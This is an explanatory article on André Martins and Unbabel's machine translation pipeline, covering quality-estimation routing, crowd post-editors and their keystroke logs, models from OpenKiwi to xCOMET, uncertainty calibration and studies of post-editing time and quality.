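# André Martins and Unbabel's human-in-the-loop approach to machine translation

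## Who Martins is and how Unbabel combined machines with human editors

André F. T. Martins is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, or software that handles human language. He received his doctorate in 2012 from a joint programme of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. He was the first student to finish that dual degree in language technology, according to CMU Portugal's *Industry Partner Interview*. He then worked at Priberam, a language-technology company that grew out of Técnico, and became head of research at the translation company Unbabel in 2015. A year later he also became an invited professor at Técnico, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *André Martins participates in the session*, and in 2018 his team won its first grant from the European Research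 Council. He held posts at both Técnico and Unbabel for years. Underline's *André Martins*, a profile on a site for conference talks, lists him as associate professor at Técnico and vice-president of AI research at Unbabel. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, March 2026), which Martins co-wrote, lists him under Técnico and the Instituto de Telecomunicações, a Portuguese research institute, but under no company.

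Vasco Pedro, João Graça and several partners founded Unbabel in Lisbon in 2013. The company translated text for businesses, mainly emails and chat messages between their support staff and customers abroad. Its method kept a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks or corrects some or all of a system's output before anyone uses it. One program translated each message, another estimated how good the translation was, and people corrected the translations with low estimates.

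The company no longer operates. On 22 August 2025 TransPerfect (2025), a large American translation business, announced that it had acquired Unbabel and would build two of its products into its own software: TowerLLM, a language model for translation, and COMET, a tool for scoring translations. TransPerfect's lawyers, Baker Botts (2025), described a narrower deal, in which the AI platform and language models, the customer relationships and "select employees" changed hands. Neither firm disclosed the price. ECO News' *Sale of Unbabel for “relatively low value” resulted in “total loss”* (2025) reported that it was low, after turnover had halved, and that some investors lost everything. ECO News' *Unbabel investor challenges sale of start-up to TransPerfect* (2026) reported that a Madrid fund that had invested in Unbabel sued Unbabel and TransPerfect that December for €12.75 million. Jornal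 Económico's *Fundador e investidor na Unbabel querem impugnar crédito de 1,3 milhões* (2026) reported that a Lisbon court declared Unbabel insolvent on 10 March 2026, and that on 2 July its creditors voted to close and liquidate it, with debts of about €15.5 million.

### From machine translation to delivery

Machine translation (MT) is the use of software to translate text from one language to another. In post-editing, a person called a post-editor corrects a machine translation. Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. A translation company has no reference for a customer's new email because nobody has translated it yet.

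Graça, then Unbabel's chief technology officer, described the system in slides for a March 2018 workshop in Boston, which he organised with Martins and a colleague, Ramón Astudillo. This was six years before Unbabel turned to an AI-only product. The slides appear in *Translation Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing* (2018), proceedings from the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas. Graça's commercial case was that machine translation was cheap and fast but not good enough, while professional translation was slow and expensive. He quoted an estimate from the market research firm CSA that all translation firms together could handle far less than 1% of the relevant content produced every day.

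A job began with machine translation. In Graça's diagram, this stage includes a translation memory, which stores earlier translations for reuse, and a router that directs the text to an MT engine. An automatic post-editing (APE) program then corrected the engine's output. Both the engine and the APE program were specific to the customer. In the interview with CMU Portugal, Martins said engines were tailored to each customer's data because people have less post-editing to do when the engine is better.

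Graça put numbers on that gain with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which people mark the errors in a translation by type and severity and compute a score from them. A higher score is better, and a text with no errors gets 100. His chart for customer support tickets has four values, 50, 65, 80 and 94, and four labels. The natural reading pairs them in rising order:

| System | MQM score |
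|---|---|
| Statistical MT (the older method, built on counts of phrases) | 50 |
| Neural MT (a neural network trained on translated text) | 65 |
| MT customised for the client | 80 |
| Professional translation | 94 |

On that reading, customisation raised the score as much as the move from statistical to neural translation did, but still left the machine 14 points below a professional. The editors' job was to close that gap. Another slide gives 94 and "20 minutes" for customer replies, so Unbabel was claiming a professional's score for its finished emails. All of these figures are the company's own, and the slides do not specify how many texts or which languages they are based on.

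Quality averaged 80 but varied a good deal from one message to the next, and the rest of the design depended on that variation. One of Graça's charts plots quality job by job and sorts the jobs into "good", "not sure" and "bad". If a company can tell these apart in advance, it can assign its editors to the doubtful and bad ones. To tell them apart, Unbabel used the quality estimate, a score that a program computed from the source text and its translation. Using this estimate to decide whether a translation goes to the customer or to a post-editor is called routing. Translations that score below a set threshold go to a post-editor. Graça's slides do not include the threshold's value.

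In AMTA's printed version of the diagram, a translation with a high estimate goes straight to the customer. One with a low estimate goes to what Unbabel called its community of translators for correction. The corrected text then goes through a second evaluation, labeled "Human QE", which applies the same kind of check to the editors' work as to the machine's.

So human editors saw only some of the translations. A post on Unbabel's blog that month, *Quality Estimation is everything that’s missing in Machine Translation* (2018), explains that a translation with a good score "gets sent to the customer without ever involving humans in the process". When the score was low, the software also marked the words it had classed as wrong, so that the editor could go to them first. Graça's example is a stilted Portuguese sentence, "Hey lá, eu sou pesaroso sobre aquele!", in which five of the nine words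 and punctuation marks are labelled "BAD".

In the diagram, people reviewed the translations with low scores, so a bad translation with a high score would have reached the customer unread. The diagram therefore doesn't support Graça's statement to the blog's interviewer that the estimation system "guarantees" that people review any translation that is not good enough. How well the editors protected customers from bad translations depended on the accuracy of the scores as well as on the editors' skill.

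Live chat left less time for editing than email did. Graça's diagram for chat has a path labeled "Skips Humans", with a note beside it that editors train the MT engine. Editors contributed to those messages earlier, through the training data.

### The editors

Most of Unbabel's editors were not professional translators. Graça's abstract for the workshop describes "a crowd of non-professional translators" whose work, combined with machine learning, reached professional quality. According to *Translator2Vec* (Góis and Martins, 2019), the editors were native or proficient speakers of both languages, though not necessarily professionals, and Unbabel tested their language skills and re-evaluated them periodically. Editors saw the whole document, along with guidelines on style and register for that kind of content.

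New editors took their first tests right after signing up, then did training tasks that earned them a rating. Only the best-rated got access to paid work for customers. Graça's slides place expert editors, annotators (who mark errors in detail) and evaluators above the ordinary editors. Unbabel also used its estimation software to fill in suspect words before annotators began.

Unbabel had to match each job in its queue to an editor. Each job had a priority and a promised delivery time, which in Graça's example ranged from 20 minutes to six days. Each editor had a rating, a native language, a set of familiar topics and a record of how long tasks took. Graça reported a rating of 3.8 for "regular distribution" of jobs and 4.6 for a "smart distribution" that used these data. Graça gave no sample size or description of the test, so the comparison is better evidence of what Unbabel was trying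 to do than of how well it worked.

The number of editors is uncertain. One of Graça's slides lists 50,000 users in the community, while his chat diagram, in the same talk, lists "100K+ translators". On the blog, also in March 2018, he gave a figure of 55,000 editors. These are again the company's own figures, and they may well count different things, since many people who signed up would never have qualified for paid tasks. The number who did the work in any one language was much smaller. The 66,268 editing sessions that Góis and Martins analysed, in two language pairs, came from 332 people.

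A tool called Smartcheck looked for more mechanical problems, which Martins described to Unbabel's blog as grammatical errors and anything that didn't follow the customer's instructions. Graça's slides list the categories as spelling, grammar, consistency, terminology, register (how formal the language is) and the customer's style guide. Smartcheck used standard language software, such as a spell checker and a syntax parser, along with what it had learned from annotators' error marks. Some of these problems can occur even in an accurate, fluent translation, which might address a bank's client too casually or use a product name that the customer has dropped.

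### Corrections and keystrokes as training data

Every correction also produced a training example. When an editor finished, Unbabel had the source text, the machine translation and the final version, and could compare the last two to see which words the editor had changed. Martins told the Unbabel interviewer that patterns in these corrections helped the company know what needed editing in similar texts before anyone saw them. In the CMU Portugal interview, he said that the quality estimation models learned from customers' data and translators' post-edits, and that these models and the translation engines kept improving as the data grew.

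However, the routing rule makes such data less useful for training the estimator. Editors did not correct translations that went straight to the customer, so most of the examples would come from translations with low scores. Mistakes in high-scoring translations were the most important ones for training, but they would go unrecorded unless someone separately checked a sample.

Unbabel also recorded how editors made each correction, using software that logged every key press and mouse click with its time. Graça gives the example of the Spanish sentence "Espero que esto es útil" ("I hope this is useful"), which needs the subjunctive. The raw log of the correction is a string of backspaces and letters with timestamps. After processing, the log shows only that the editor deleted "es" and inserted "sea".

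Góis and Martins built *Translator2Vec* on logs like these. Their data cover customer service emails translated from English into French (149 editors) and German (183 editors). The emails average about 117 words and punctuation marks. Each one went to an editor after machine translation, and Góis and Martins describe no routing step. They converted every session into a sequence of actions from a short list, including inserting, deleting or replacing a word, jumping forward or back, clicking, selecting and waiting. In one session, the machine had translated "our system will translate" as "notre système se traduira par". The editor waited 23 seconds, jumped to the second sentence, deleted "se", deleted "par", paused for seven seconds, went back a word and replaced the verb with "traduit".

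The first experiment tested whether a neural network could identify the editor from such a sequence. Góis and Martins picked seven prolific editors for German and six for French, with equal numbers of documents from each. They also hid all but the 50 most common words so that vocabulary would not reveal the editor. The network identified the right editor in 84.37% of German sessions and 67.07% of French ones, compared with 14.3% and 16.7% for guessing. In preliminary tests, mouse activity alone gave about 55% accuracy. The best rival model, which used the machine's text and the corrected text but none of the steps between, reached only 30.12% and 35.06%, so people evidently edit in very individual ways that show little in the finished text.

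To identify an editor, the network first turned each session into a list of numbers. The average of an editor's lists over many sessions gave a profile of that editor. These profiles suggested two working styles. Some editors seemed to read the whole message first and then correct it from start to finish, while others seemed to read as they typed and move back and forth. The evidence for this is modest. Editors who paused longer at the start tended to jump back less, but the correlation was only about −0.4 for French and −0.3 for German.

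Góis and Martins also trained a model to predict how long a post-editor would take per word from the source text and the machine translation. Adding a profile of the editor, built from up to ten earlier sessions, raised the correlation between predicted and actual times (on a logarithmic scale) from 0.18 to 0.48 for French and from 0.24 to 0.39 for German. A company that promises delivery in 20 minutes has an obvious use for such forecasts, and the paper states its commercial aim openly. It describes an industry moving towards a human who "only intervenes when needed", and it treats that person's productivity as something to maximise. The experiments measured identity and speed, but did not test whether one style of editing produced better translations than another.

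The timing result also counts against using editing time to measure translation quality, as some earlier work had done on the assumption that a bad translation takes longer to fix. If the time depends this much on who is editing, a translation can look poor because it went to a slow editor. Góis and Martins point out that such measurements can be biased when different types of translators edit different documents, as they would under a system that matches editors to jobs.

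## How software estimates the quality of a translation

Researchers usually score a machine translation by comparing it with a reference translation, assuming that a closer match means a better translation. A common measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that the two texts share. Lucia Specia's slides for a lecture in Prague, *Translation Quality Assessment* (2016), show how much the score depends on the reference. A machine had translated a Chinese sentence as "But all this is beyond the control of you." This translation scored 0.427 against one human version, "But all this is beyond your control", and 0.055 against another, "But you can't choose that".

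Collecting more references reduces that problem, but according to Specia's slides, the method still doesn't work for a system in use, because new texts such as customers' emails come without a reference.

A quality estimation program learns from past translations that people have corrected or scored, and predicts how they would correct or score a new one. In *Pushing the Limits of Translation Quality Estimation*, Martins, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2017) name three uses for these predictions: telling a reader how reliable a translation is, deciding whether it is ready to publish or needs post-editing, and highlighting the words to change. One score per sentence is enough for the first two uses, but highlighting requires a prediction for every word.

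### Turning corrections into scores and labels

Paying people to label each word of a translation as right or wrong is slow and expensive. Martins and colleagues point out that translation companies can get these labels for free from their editors' corrections.

Fabio Kepler (2019), in *Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, a set of slides from Unbabel's AI team, gives a short example. The machine wrote "I really like Machine Translation" and the post-editor changed it to "I love Machine Translation !" Kepler counts the exclamation mark as a word. Nuno Guerreiro (2023), in *Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, a later Unbabel talk with the same title, sets out the labels in order:

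| Machine's word | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I | none | OK |
| really | delete | BAD |
| like | replace with "love" | BAD |
| Machine | none | OK |
| Translation | none | OK |
| (gap at the end) | insert "!" | BAD |

The score for the whole sentence is HTER, or human-targeted translation error rate. It is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text:

HTER = 3 edits / 5 words = 0.6

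A lower HTER is better, and a translation that the post-editor left alone has an HTER of 0.

Researchers check predicted labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the BAD label, precision is the share of words marked BAD that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad words that the program marked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Most words in a typical machine translation are fine, so a program could do well on the OK label by calling everything OK, without finding a single error. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions on shared data, used a measure that gives such a program zero:

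F1-mult = F1 for OK × F1 for BAD

Ignoring the gap, suppose a program marks only "like" as BAD in Kepler's sentence. It has found one of the two bad words with no false alarms, so its F1 for BAD is 0.67. It has labeled four words OK, three of them correctly, so its F1 for OK is 0.86. The product of these scores, F1-mult, is 0.57, or 57%, even though four of the five labels (80%) are correct.

### The 2017 system

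In 2017, Martins and colleagues published a system that reached an F1-mult of 57.5%. It began with a linear classifier, a program that adds up weighted evidence for each label. The researchers chose the kinds of evidence by hand: the word, its neighbours, the source word it translates, its part of speech and its grammatical role. The classifier also used the label of the neighbouring word. The researchers then built a neural network that used the words, their neighbours and their parts of speech, but learned how to combine them itself.

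The researchers combined the two by stacking, which means they gave the network's predictions to the linear classifier as extra input. A network is more accurate on the sentences it was trained on than on new ones, so a classifier that learned only from predictions on those training sentences would rely on the network too heavily. To avoid this, they split the training data into ten parts and got the predictions for each part from a network trained on the other nine.

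The bigger improvement came from automatic post-editing (APE). A computer can compare an APE program's correction with the original translation, just as it would a human's correction, and label the words that the program changed as BAD. Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt and Roman Grundkiewicz, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, had built the APE system that won WMT's 2016 competition, and they joined Unbabel's researchers for this work.

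The team had only 12,000 human-corrected sentences for training, so it added about half a million artificial examples. Each began with an ordinary German sentence, which served as the corrected text. One program translated it into English to produce the source, and another translated the English back into German to produce the flawed machine translation.

| System, tested on English–German | F1-mult |
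|---|---|
| Unbabel's winning entry of 2016 | 49.5% |
| Linear classifier with neural network | 50.3% |
| APE system, tuned to predict labels | 55.7% |
| All three combined | 57.5% |

Combining the methods helped because they made different mistakes. In sentences of fewer than five words, the linear and neural system marked too few words as BAD and the APE system marked too many. Together they came closer to the true number.

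The team estimated a whole sentence's HTER by averaging the share of words labelled BAD and the number of edits the APE program made relative to sentence length. The correlation between predicted and actual HTER was 0.656, compared with a previous best of 0.525. The predictions accounted for about 43% of the variation in how much editing sentences needed. On an older English–Spanish test set, the correlation was only 0.450.

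On its blog, Unbabel (2017) illustrated the work with the stilted Portuguese apology that Graça later used in his slides. This system marked all seven words as wrong and accepted only the comma and the exclamation mark. It scored the sentence 0.222, or two out of nine, so the score appears to be the share of items labelled OK. Unbabel also said that nobody should expect a perfect estimator soon, because a company that had one could generate many candidate translations and pick the best, which would nearly solve machine translation itself.

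These results are dated. WMT's 2016 competition used older translation systems, and by 2019 its estimation task covered only neural ones, which can make different mistakes. Later scores also come from other languages and test sets, so comparing them with 57.5% does not directly measure progress.

### From OpenKiwi to xCOMET

In 2019 Unbabel released its estimation software for anyone to use. *OpenKiwi* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019) describes the package, which included the 2017 neural network and a newer design, the predictor-estimator, that researchers outside Unbabel had invented. The predictor learns to predict each word of a translation from the source text and the words on either side. The estimator then uses the predictor's internal calculations to label each word OK or BAD. The predictor can learn from ordinary translations, which are much easier to find than post-edited ones.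 OpenKiwi's predictor learned from 3.4 million sentence pairs.

On WMT's 2018 data, OpenKiwi's F1-mult was 62.7% for translations from an older statistical system and 44.8% for those from a neural system. This may mean that errors in neural translations are harder to spot, although the neural data also had only about half as many training examples. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Kepler, Trénous and colleagues (2019) replaced the predictor with BERT and XLM, general language models that others had trained on large amounts of text. Their entries came first in every part of that year's competition.

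*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), which Martins did not co-write, presents a tool for comparing translation systems when a reference is available. TransPerfect later acquired the tool. Because the original version needed a reference, it could not have routed customers' emails. A multilingual language model converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small network then compares the lists and produces a score. Two translations with few words in common can still have similar lists, so COMET depends less than BLEU on the wording of the reference.

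COMET could also be trained to predict different measures of quality. One version predicted HTER, and another predicted MQM scores that Unbabel's annotators had given to customer support chats. A third learned from direct assessments, in which a person rates a translation from 0 to 100, but its developers first converted these ratings into judgements of which translation was better. This version did best at ranking translations from English for seven of eight target languages.

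*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which Martins co-wrote, combined the two lines of work. The team first trained the model on human ratings with references included, because references made more training data usable, and then adapted it to estimate quality from the source and translation alone. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced versions with up to 10.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A combination of four models had an average rank correlation with human scores of 0.594, compared with 0.485 for the 2022 model. The correlation varied widely by language pair, from 0.739 for English–Tamil to 0.448 for English–German and 0.389 for English–Telugu. A company that used one such model for all its languages would route translations much more accurately in some than in others.

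Guerreiro, Rei, Martins and colleagues (2023) built *xCOMET*, a model that scores a sentence and marks stretches of text in it as minor, major or critical errors. The marks show an editor what is wrong, which a single score does not, and how much each error matters, which OK or BAD labels leave out. The model works with or without a reference translation.

| System | Takes in | Learned from | Puts out |
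|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKiwi (2019) | Source and translation | Post-edited translations, plus ordinary translations for the predictor | HTER; OK or BAD for words, gaps and source words |
| COMET (2020) | Source, translation and reference | HTER, MQM or ranked direct assessments, depending on the version | One score |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Source and translation | 657,000 direct assessments, then smaller sets with direct assessments, MQM or post-edits | One score; OK or BAD for words |
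| xCOMET (2023) | Translation with source, reference or both | About 1 million direct assessments and 176,000 MQM examples, some with artificial errors | One score; error spans with severity |

xCOMET was still much better at scoring sentences than at locating errors. Without a reference, the larger model's marked spans had an F1 of 0.255 against those of human annotators, compared with 0.280 when it had a reference. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reached 0.262 without one. An editor who relied on the highlighting would have missed many errors or checked many words that were fine, or both.

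### Editing effort and harm

All these programs are trained to predict how people edited earlier translations, rated them or marked their errors. The choice of training data therefore determines what "quality" means. Specia's slides list several possible meanings, including whether a company can publish the text as it is, whether a reader can get the gist, and how much effort it would take to fix it.

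Two of her examples show how much the effort of fixing a translation can differ from how badly it misleads a reader. Martins repeated both in a Lisbon talk, *Translation Quality Estimation* (2017), and credited her slides as the main basis for that part of it. In one, the correct translation is "Do not buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" but the machine left out "not". A translator can fix this in a second, but a customer who can't read the original gets the opposite of the intended advice. In the other, the machine wrote "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last." The reader can work out the meaning, but an editor has to rewrite nearly the whole sentence to make it read well.

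HTER ranks these two translations in the wrong order for the reader. If punctuation marks count as words, as in Kepler's example, restoring "not" takes one edit in an 11-word sentence, for an HTER of 0.09. Turning the battery sentence into Specia's corrected version takes 13 edits over 15 words, for an HTER of 0.87. A company that set its threshold between those values would send the battery sentence to an editor and the sentence missing "not" straight to the customer. Better prediction would not fix this, because a perfect estimator of HTER would give the same scores.

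The 2017 system also had a problem with missing words, because it labelled only the words in the translation and so could not mark an absent "not" as BAD. Martins and colleagues acknowledged that such omissions added nothing to the estimate based on labels, though the APE program could still catch one by inserting the word. OpenKiwi addressed this by also labelling gaps where words might be missing, but gaps proved harder to judge than words. On neural translations, its F1-mult was 22.9% for gaps, about half its score for words.

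MQM comes closer to measuring harm because annotators record how serious each error is. In xCOMET's version, a minor error counts as 1 point, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 10. The program subtracts the total from 25 and divides the result by 25, with a minimum score of 0. If an annotator marked the missing "not" as critical, that sentence would get 0.6. If the battery sentence had three minor errors, it would get 0.88 and correctly rank above the sentence missing "not".

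However, ten minor errors also produce a score of 0.6. A clumsy but accurate translation can therefore get the same score as one that reverses an instruction, and no score threshold can separate them. A company worried mainly about harm could instead send every translation with a suspected critical error to a person, whatever its overall score. xCOMET's output makes this rule possible, provided that xCOMET detects the errors.

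Critical errors are rare in the data these programs learn from. In the translated Amazon reviews that WMT used in 2019, about 4% of the marked errors were critical, according to Kepler and colleagues. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore added artificial critical errors to xCOMET's training data, such as translations that had nothing to do with the source. To test xCOMET, they then took translations into English in which it had found no errors and used a program to add some, for example by changing a number or a negation.

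xCOMET did well on negation. It found no error in only 0.2% of the damaged translations from Chinese and in 4% to 5% of those from Hebrew, depending on the size of the model. It did less well when a language model had filled in part of the sentence with new words, and the larger version missed 17% of those cases from Chinese. The damage was artificial and the surrounding text was clean, so real errors may be harder to find.

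The overall score fell less than one might expect from these detection rates. In the translations from Chinese, changing a negation lowered the score by a median of about 20 points out of 100, so a translation that started near the top could still score above the threshold after its meaning had been reversed. This drop was measured with xCOMET's combined score, which uses a reference translation as well as the source.

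References still gave an advantage in 2025, when WMT (2025) merged its competitions for reference-based scoring and quality estimation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported that large language models were good at comparing whole translation systems, but that standard reference-based tools were better at scoring individual segments. They also described accurate error detection as a persistent challenge. Routing depends on judging individual texts without a reference.

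## Whether the quality score can be trusted and whether human editing helps

By raising its threshold, a company can reduce the number of bad translations that reach customers unread, but its editors then have to check more translations that were fine. In this invented example, a machine produces 1,000 translations, of which 100 are bad:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to editors | 250 | 450 |
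| Bad translations among these | 80 | 95 |
| Sent straight to customers | 750 | 550 |
| Bad translations among these | 20 | 5 |

The stricter threshold requires 200 extra checks and catches 15 more bad translations. About one in 13 of the extra translations checked is bad, compared with about one in three of those editors check at the looser threshold. Whether the extra checks are worth paying for depends on how much harm a bad translation does.

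To estimate how many bad translations had gone out, the company would need to check a fairly large sample of the 750. A sample of 50 would contain one or two bad ones on average, and often none.

### Uncertainty in the score itself

COMET and similar tools give a single quality score without estimating how far off it might be. Between 2021 and 2023, Martins and several co-authors published three papers on measuring that uncertainty.

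*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Russian translation of "She said, 'That's not going to work'" that meant something like "that's not willing to work". On a scale where an average translation gets about 0, a human rater gave it −0.815 and COMET gave it 0.586. The researchers' modified version of COMET gave it 0.149, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which includes the human score. For a correct translation of the same sentence, the interval was much narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374.

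To get an interval, the program needs several scores for the same translation. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one model by running it 100 times and switching off a random tenth of its units each time, so that the scores differ slightly. The alternative, deep ensembles, uses five models that the researchers trained from different random starting points. In both cases, the program calculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the scores and assumes that they follow a bell curve:

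95% interval = μ ± 1.96σ

The raw spread depended heavily on settings such as the dropout rate, so the team rescaled it using translations that people had scored. The aim was good calibration, meaning that a 95% interval contains the human score 95% of the time, a 50% interval contains it half the time, and so on. For English–German, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 1.4 percentage points with Monte Carlo dropout, compared with 7.9 when every translation got an interval of the same width.

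The intervals were less useful for identifying which scores were wrong. Across nine language pairs, the correlation between the uncertainty and the actual error ranged from 0.02 to 0.48. It was 0.26 to 0.41 on two language pairs with MQM ratings, which are more reliable.

A router could use the interval to calculate the chance that a translation's true quality is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0, both Russian translations would pass on their COMET scores, but the intervals imply a 39% chance that the first one's true quality is below 0 and almost no chance for the second. A company could send every translation with a risk above, say, 10% to an editor. Glushkova and colleagues tested ranking by risk as a way to find the worst 2% of a set of English–German translations, using another program's translation in place of a human reference. It found more of the worst translations than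 ranking by score, except in very short lists, where the methods found about the same number.

In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022), Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues separated two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as disagreement between human raters or a poor reference translation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and grows when a text is unlike the training data. A translation company would face epistemic uncertainty whenever it took on a customer in an unfamiliar industry.

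The 2021 methods handled unfamiliar text badly. In an English–Russian test, they assigned lower uncertainty to TED talks, which were unlike the training data, than to news, which was similar to it. Zerva and colleagues instead trained a second model on a separate set of human-scored translations to predict the size of the first model's errors. This method correctly assigned higher uncertainty to the talks.

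For noise in the data, they trained a single model to produce both a score and a variance, σ², by minimising:

(human score − predicted score)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong score, but the second term penalizes the variance itself, so the total is lowest when the variance is large only where errors tend to be large. On MQM data, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.31 with this method and 0.29 with the second model, up from 0.18 with Monte Carlo dropout. Both new methods were also much faster than running a model 100 times. However, a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation in the errors unexplained.

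In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins (2023) checked how often intervals meant to contain the human score 90% of the time did so. Before rescaling, the rate was 24% for Monte Carlo dropout and 29% for deep ensembles. The 2021 rescaling raised both to about 66%, so a method can have a small calibration error averaged over all confidence levels and still fall far short at the level a company cares about.

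They corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. For each translation in a human-scored set that the model has not seen, the program calculates how many times wider the interval would have to be to reach the human score. It then finds the factor that is large enough for 90% of the set and multiplies the width of every new interval by it. The factor was 8.0 for Monte Carlo dropout but only 1.14 for the method with a second model. Coverage then reached about 90% for every method, which conformal prediction guarantees on average if new translations are like those in the set.

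This reliability required wide intervals, which averaged between 2.3 and 3.1 points. If human scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a fixed interval of 3.3 points would cover 90% of translations without any model. Many of the intervals were therefore probably too wide to help much in sorting individual translations.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With Monte Carlo dropout, coverage was below 50% for the worst translations, which people had scored −1.5 or lower. Calculating a separate factor for each language pair made coverage more even across languages. Doing the same for each level of quality helped the worst translations, but their coverage stayed far below 90%. Zerva and Martins suspect this is because the program has to choose the factor using its own predicted score, which may be wrong. This is a serious limitation for routing, because a bad translation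 with a high score is likely to get a misleading interval too.

Apart from the search for the worst 2%, these experiments mostly used human references, which a router does not have. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) applied conformal prediction to quality estimation without references. Its method did better than one that assumed the same uncertainty for every translation, but according to Zerva and Martins, it did not examine coverage.

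### Quality estimation in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* lists the balance between precision and recall as a persistent problem in error detection. Programs that mark more real errors also tend to mark more correct words, much as a stricter threshold sends more good translations to editors. The organisers also found that working reliably across many languages remained an unsolved problem in every part of the competition.

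A small test from the same year shows that xCOMET can still miss severe errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in translations, for example by removing a negation or changing a number. The largest version of xCOMET marked more than 62% of them but missed some. A simpler method used Monte Carlo dropout on the translation model and marked words whose probability varied between runs. It caught all 13 errors in both languages tested. However, the translation model had not produced these errors, so they may have been easier for this method to find than the model's own mistakes.

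For its October 2026 conference, WMT (2026) introduced a task that closely resembles Unbabel's routing decision. Programs must identify, without using a reference translation, which translations people can publish or use without further human intervention. A translation counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. WMT's description of the task contains no results.

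The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted labels with true ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that gives every translation the same label. In the invented example above, the coefficient is 0.42 for the looser threshold and 0.34 for the stricter one, even though the looser one lets through four times as many bad translations. A company worried about harm would learn more from the precision of the "error-free" label, which is 97.3% for the looser threshold and 99.1% for the stricter one. WMT plans to calculate precision as a secondary measure.

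### Marking suspect words for editors

Three studies of professional translators are relevant to Unbabel's use of human editing, but none tested Unbabel's pipeline or its mostly non-professional editors.

Sarti and colleagues tested whether marks like Unbabel's on suspect words help editors. Of the study's 42 professionals, 24 corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. Everyone working in a language corrected the same texts. In each language, three editors worked under each of four conditions: no marks, marks from xCOMET, marks from the dropout method, and marks on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The researchers balanced the groups by editing speed. Six other professionals, three in each language, had made the earlier changes, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

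| Marks shown | Text edited, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Share of edited text that had marks, Italian | Share of edited text that had marks, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Human-made | 12% | 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Dropout method | 13% | 11% | 21% | 36% |
| xCOMET | 16% | 9% | 22% | 33% |

No type of marking made editors consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual editor, as Góis and Martins had found with Unbabel's own editors, and the kind of text also mattered. The editors who had seen marks later worked without them, which allowed a comparison. With marks, two-thirds of them were slower on biomedical texts, taking up to twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that marks in biomedical texts led to slow checks of terminology, while errors of style in social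 media posts were quick to fix.

Italian editors changed more than twice as much text when they saw marks, while Dutch editors changed about a third less. Each condition had only three people per language, so some of this may reflect differences between the individual editors.

Editing improved the translations under all four conditions, often by nearly as much as the scoring scale allowed. Overall quality differed little between conditions, but editors who saw marks corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted critical errors. Most of these editors said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found the marks distracting.

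These results support sending doubtful translations to people. The researchers chose documents with middling xCOMET scores and at least three marked errors, the kind of text a router would often pick out. However, the results weaken the case for using word marks to save editors' time. Even the human-made marks, which were much more accurate than the software's, did not make editors reliably faster.

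### The time and cost of post-editing

Martins had said that better translation engines leave people with less post-editing to do. In a Czech experiment, *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) found that editors made fewer changes to translations from better engines but did not reliably spend less time on them. Fifteen professionals each worked through the same 99 passages from eight English documents. For each document, an editor received a translation from one of 13 machine systems, a human translation or no translation. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the results.

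Editors needed 5.1 seconds per word for the system with the lowest BLEU score and 8.0 seconds for one of the highest-scoring systems. They took 6.0 seconds per word to translate from scratch, hardly more than the average of 5.8 seconds for the 13 machine systems. Some of this variation probably comes from differences between editors, because each system's eight documents went to eight different people. The experiment also compared whole systems, so it does not show whether editors spend less time on individual messages with high quality estimates.

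The evidence that editing improved quality was clearer. Reviewers rated the severity of errors, and the average per sentence for one of the best systems was 0.83 before editing and 0.28 after, compared with 0.61 for translations made from scratch.

Google researchers reached a similar result with newer systems. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, compared 11 ways of producing translations, some with people alone, some with machines alone and some with both. Their MQM scores count error points, so lower is better:

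| Version | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| New professional translation | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| Top-ranked machine system | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| Top-ranked system, edited by a person | 2.98 | 1.87 |
| Middle-ranked machine system | 6.45 | 3.98 |
| Middle-ranked system, edited by a person | 3.83 | 2.23 |
| New professional translation, edited by a language model | 2.76 | 1.82 |

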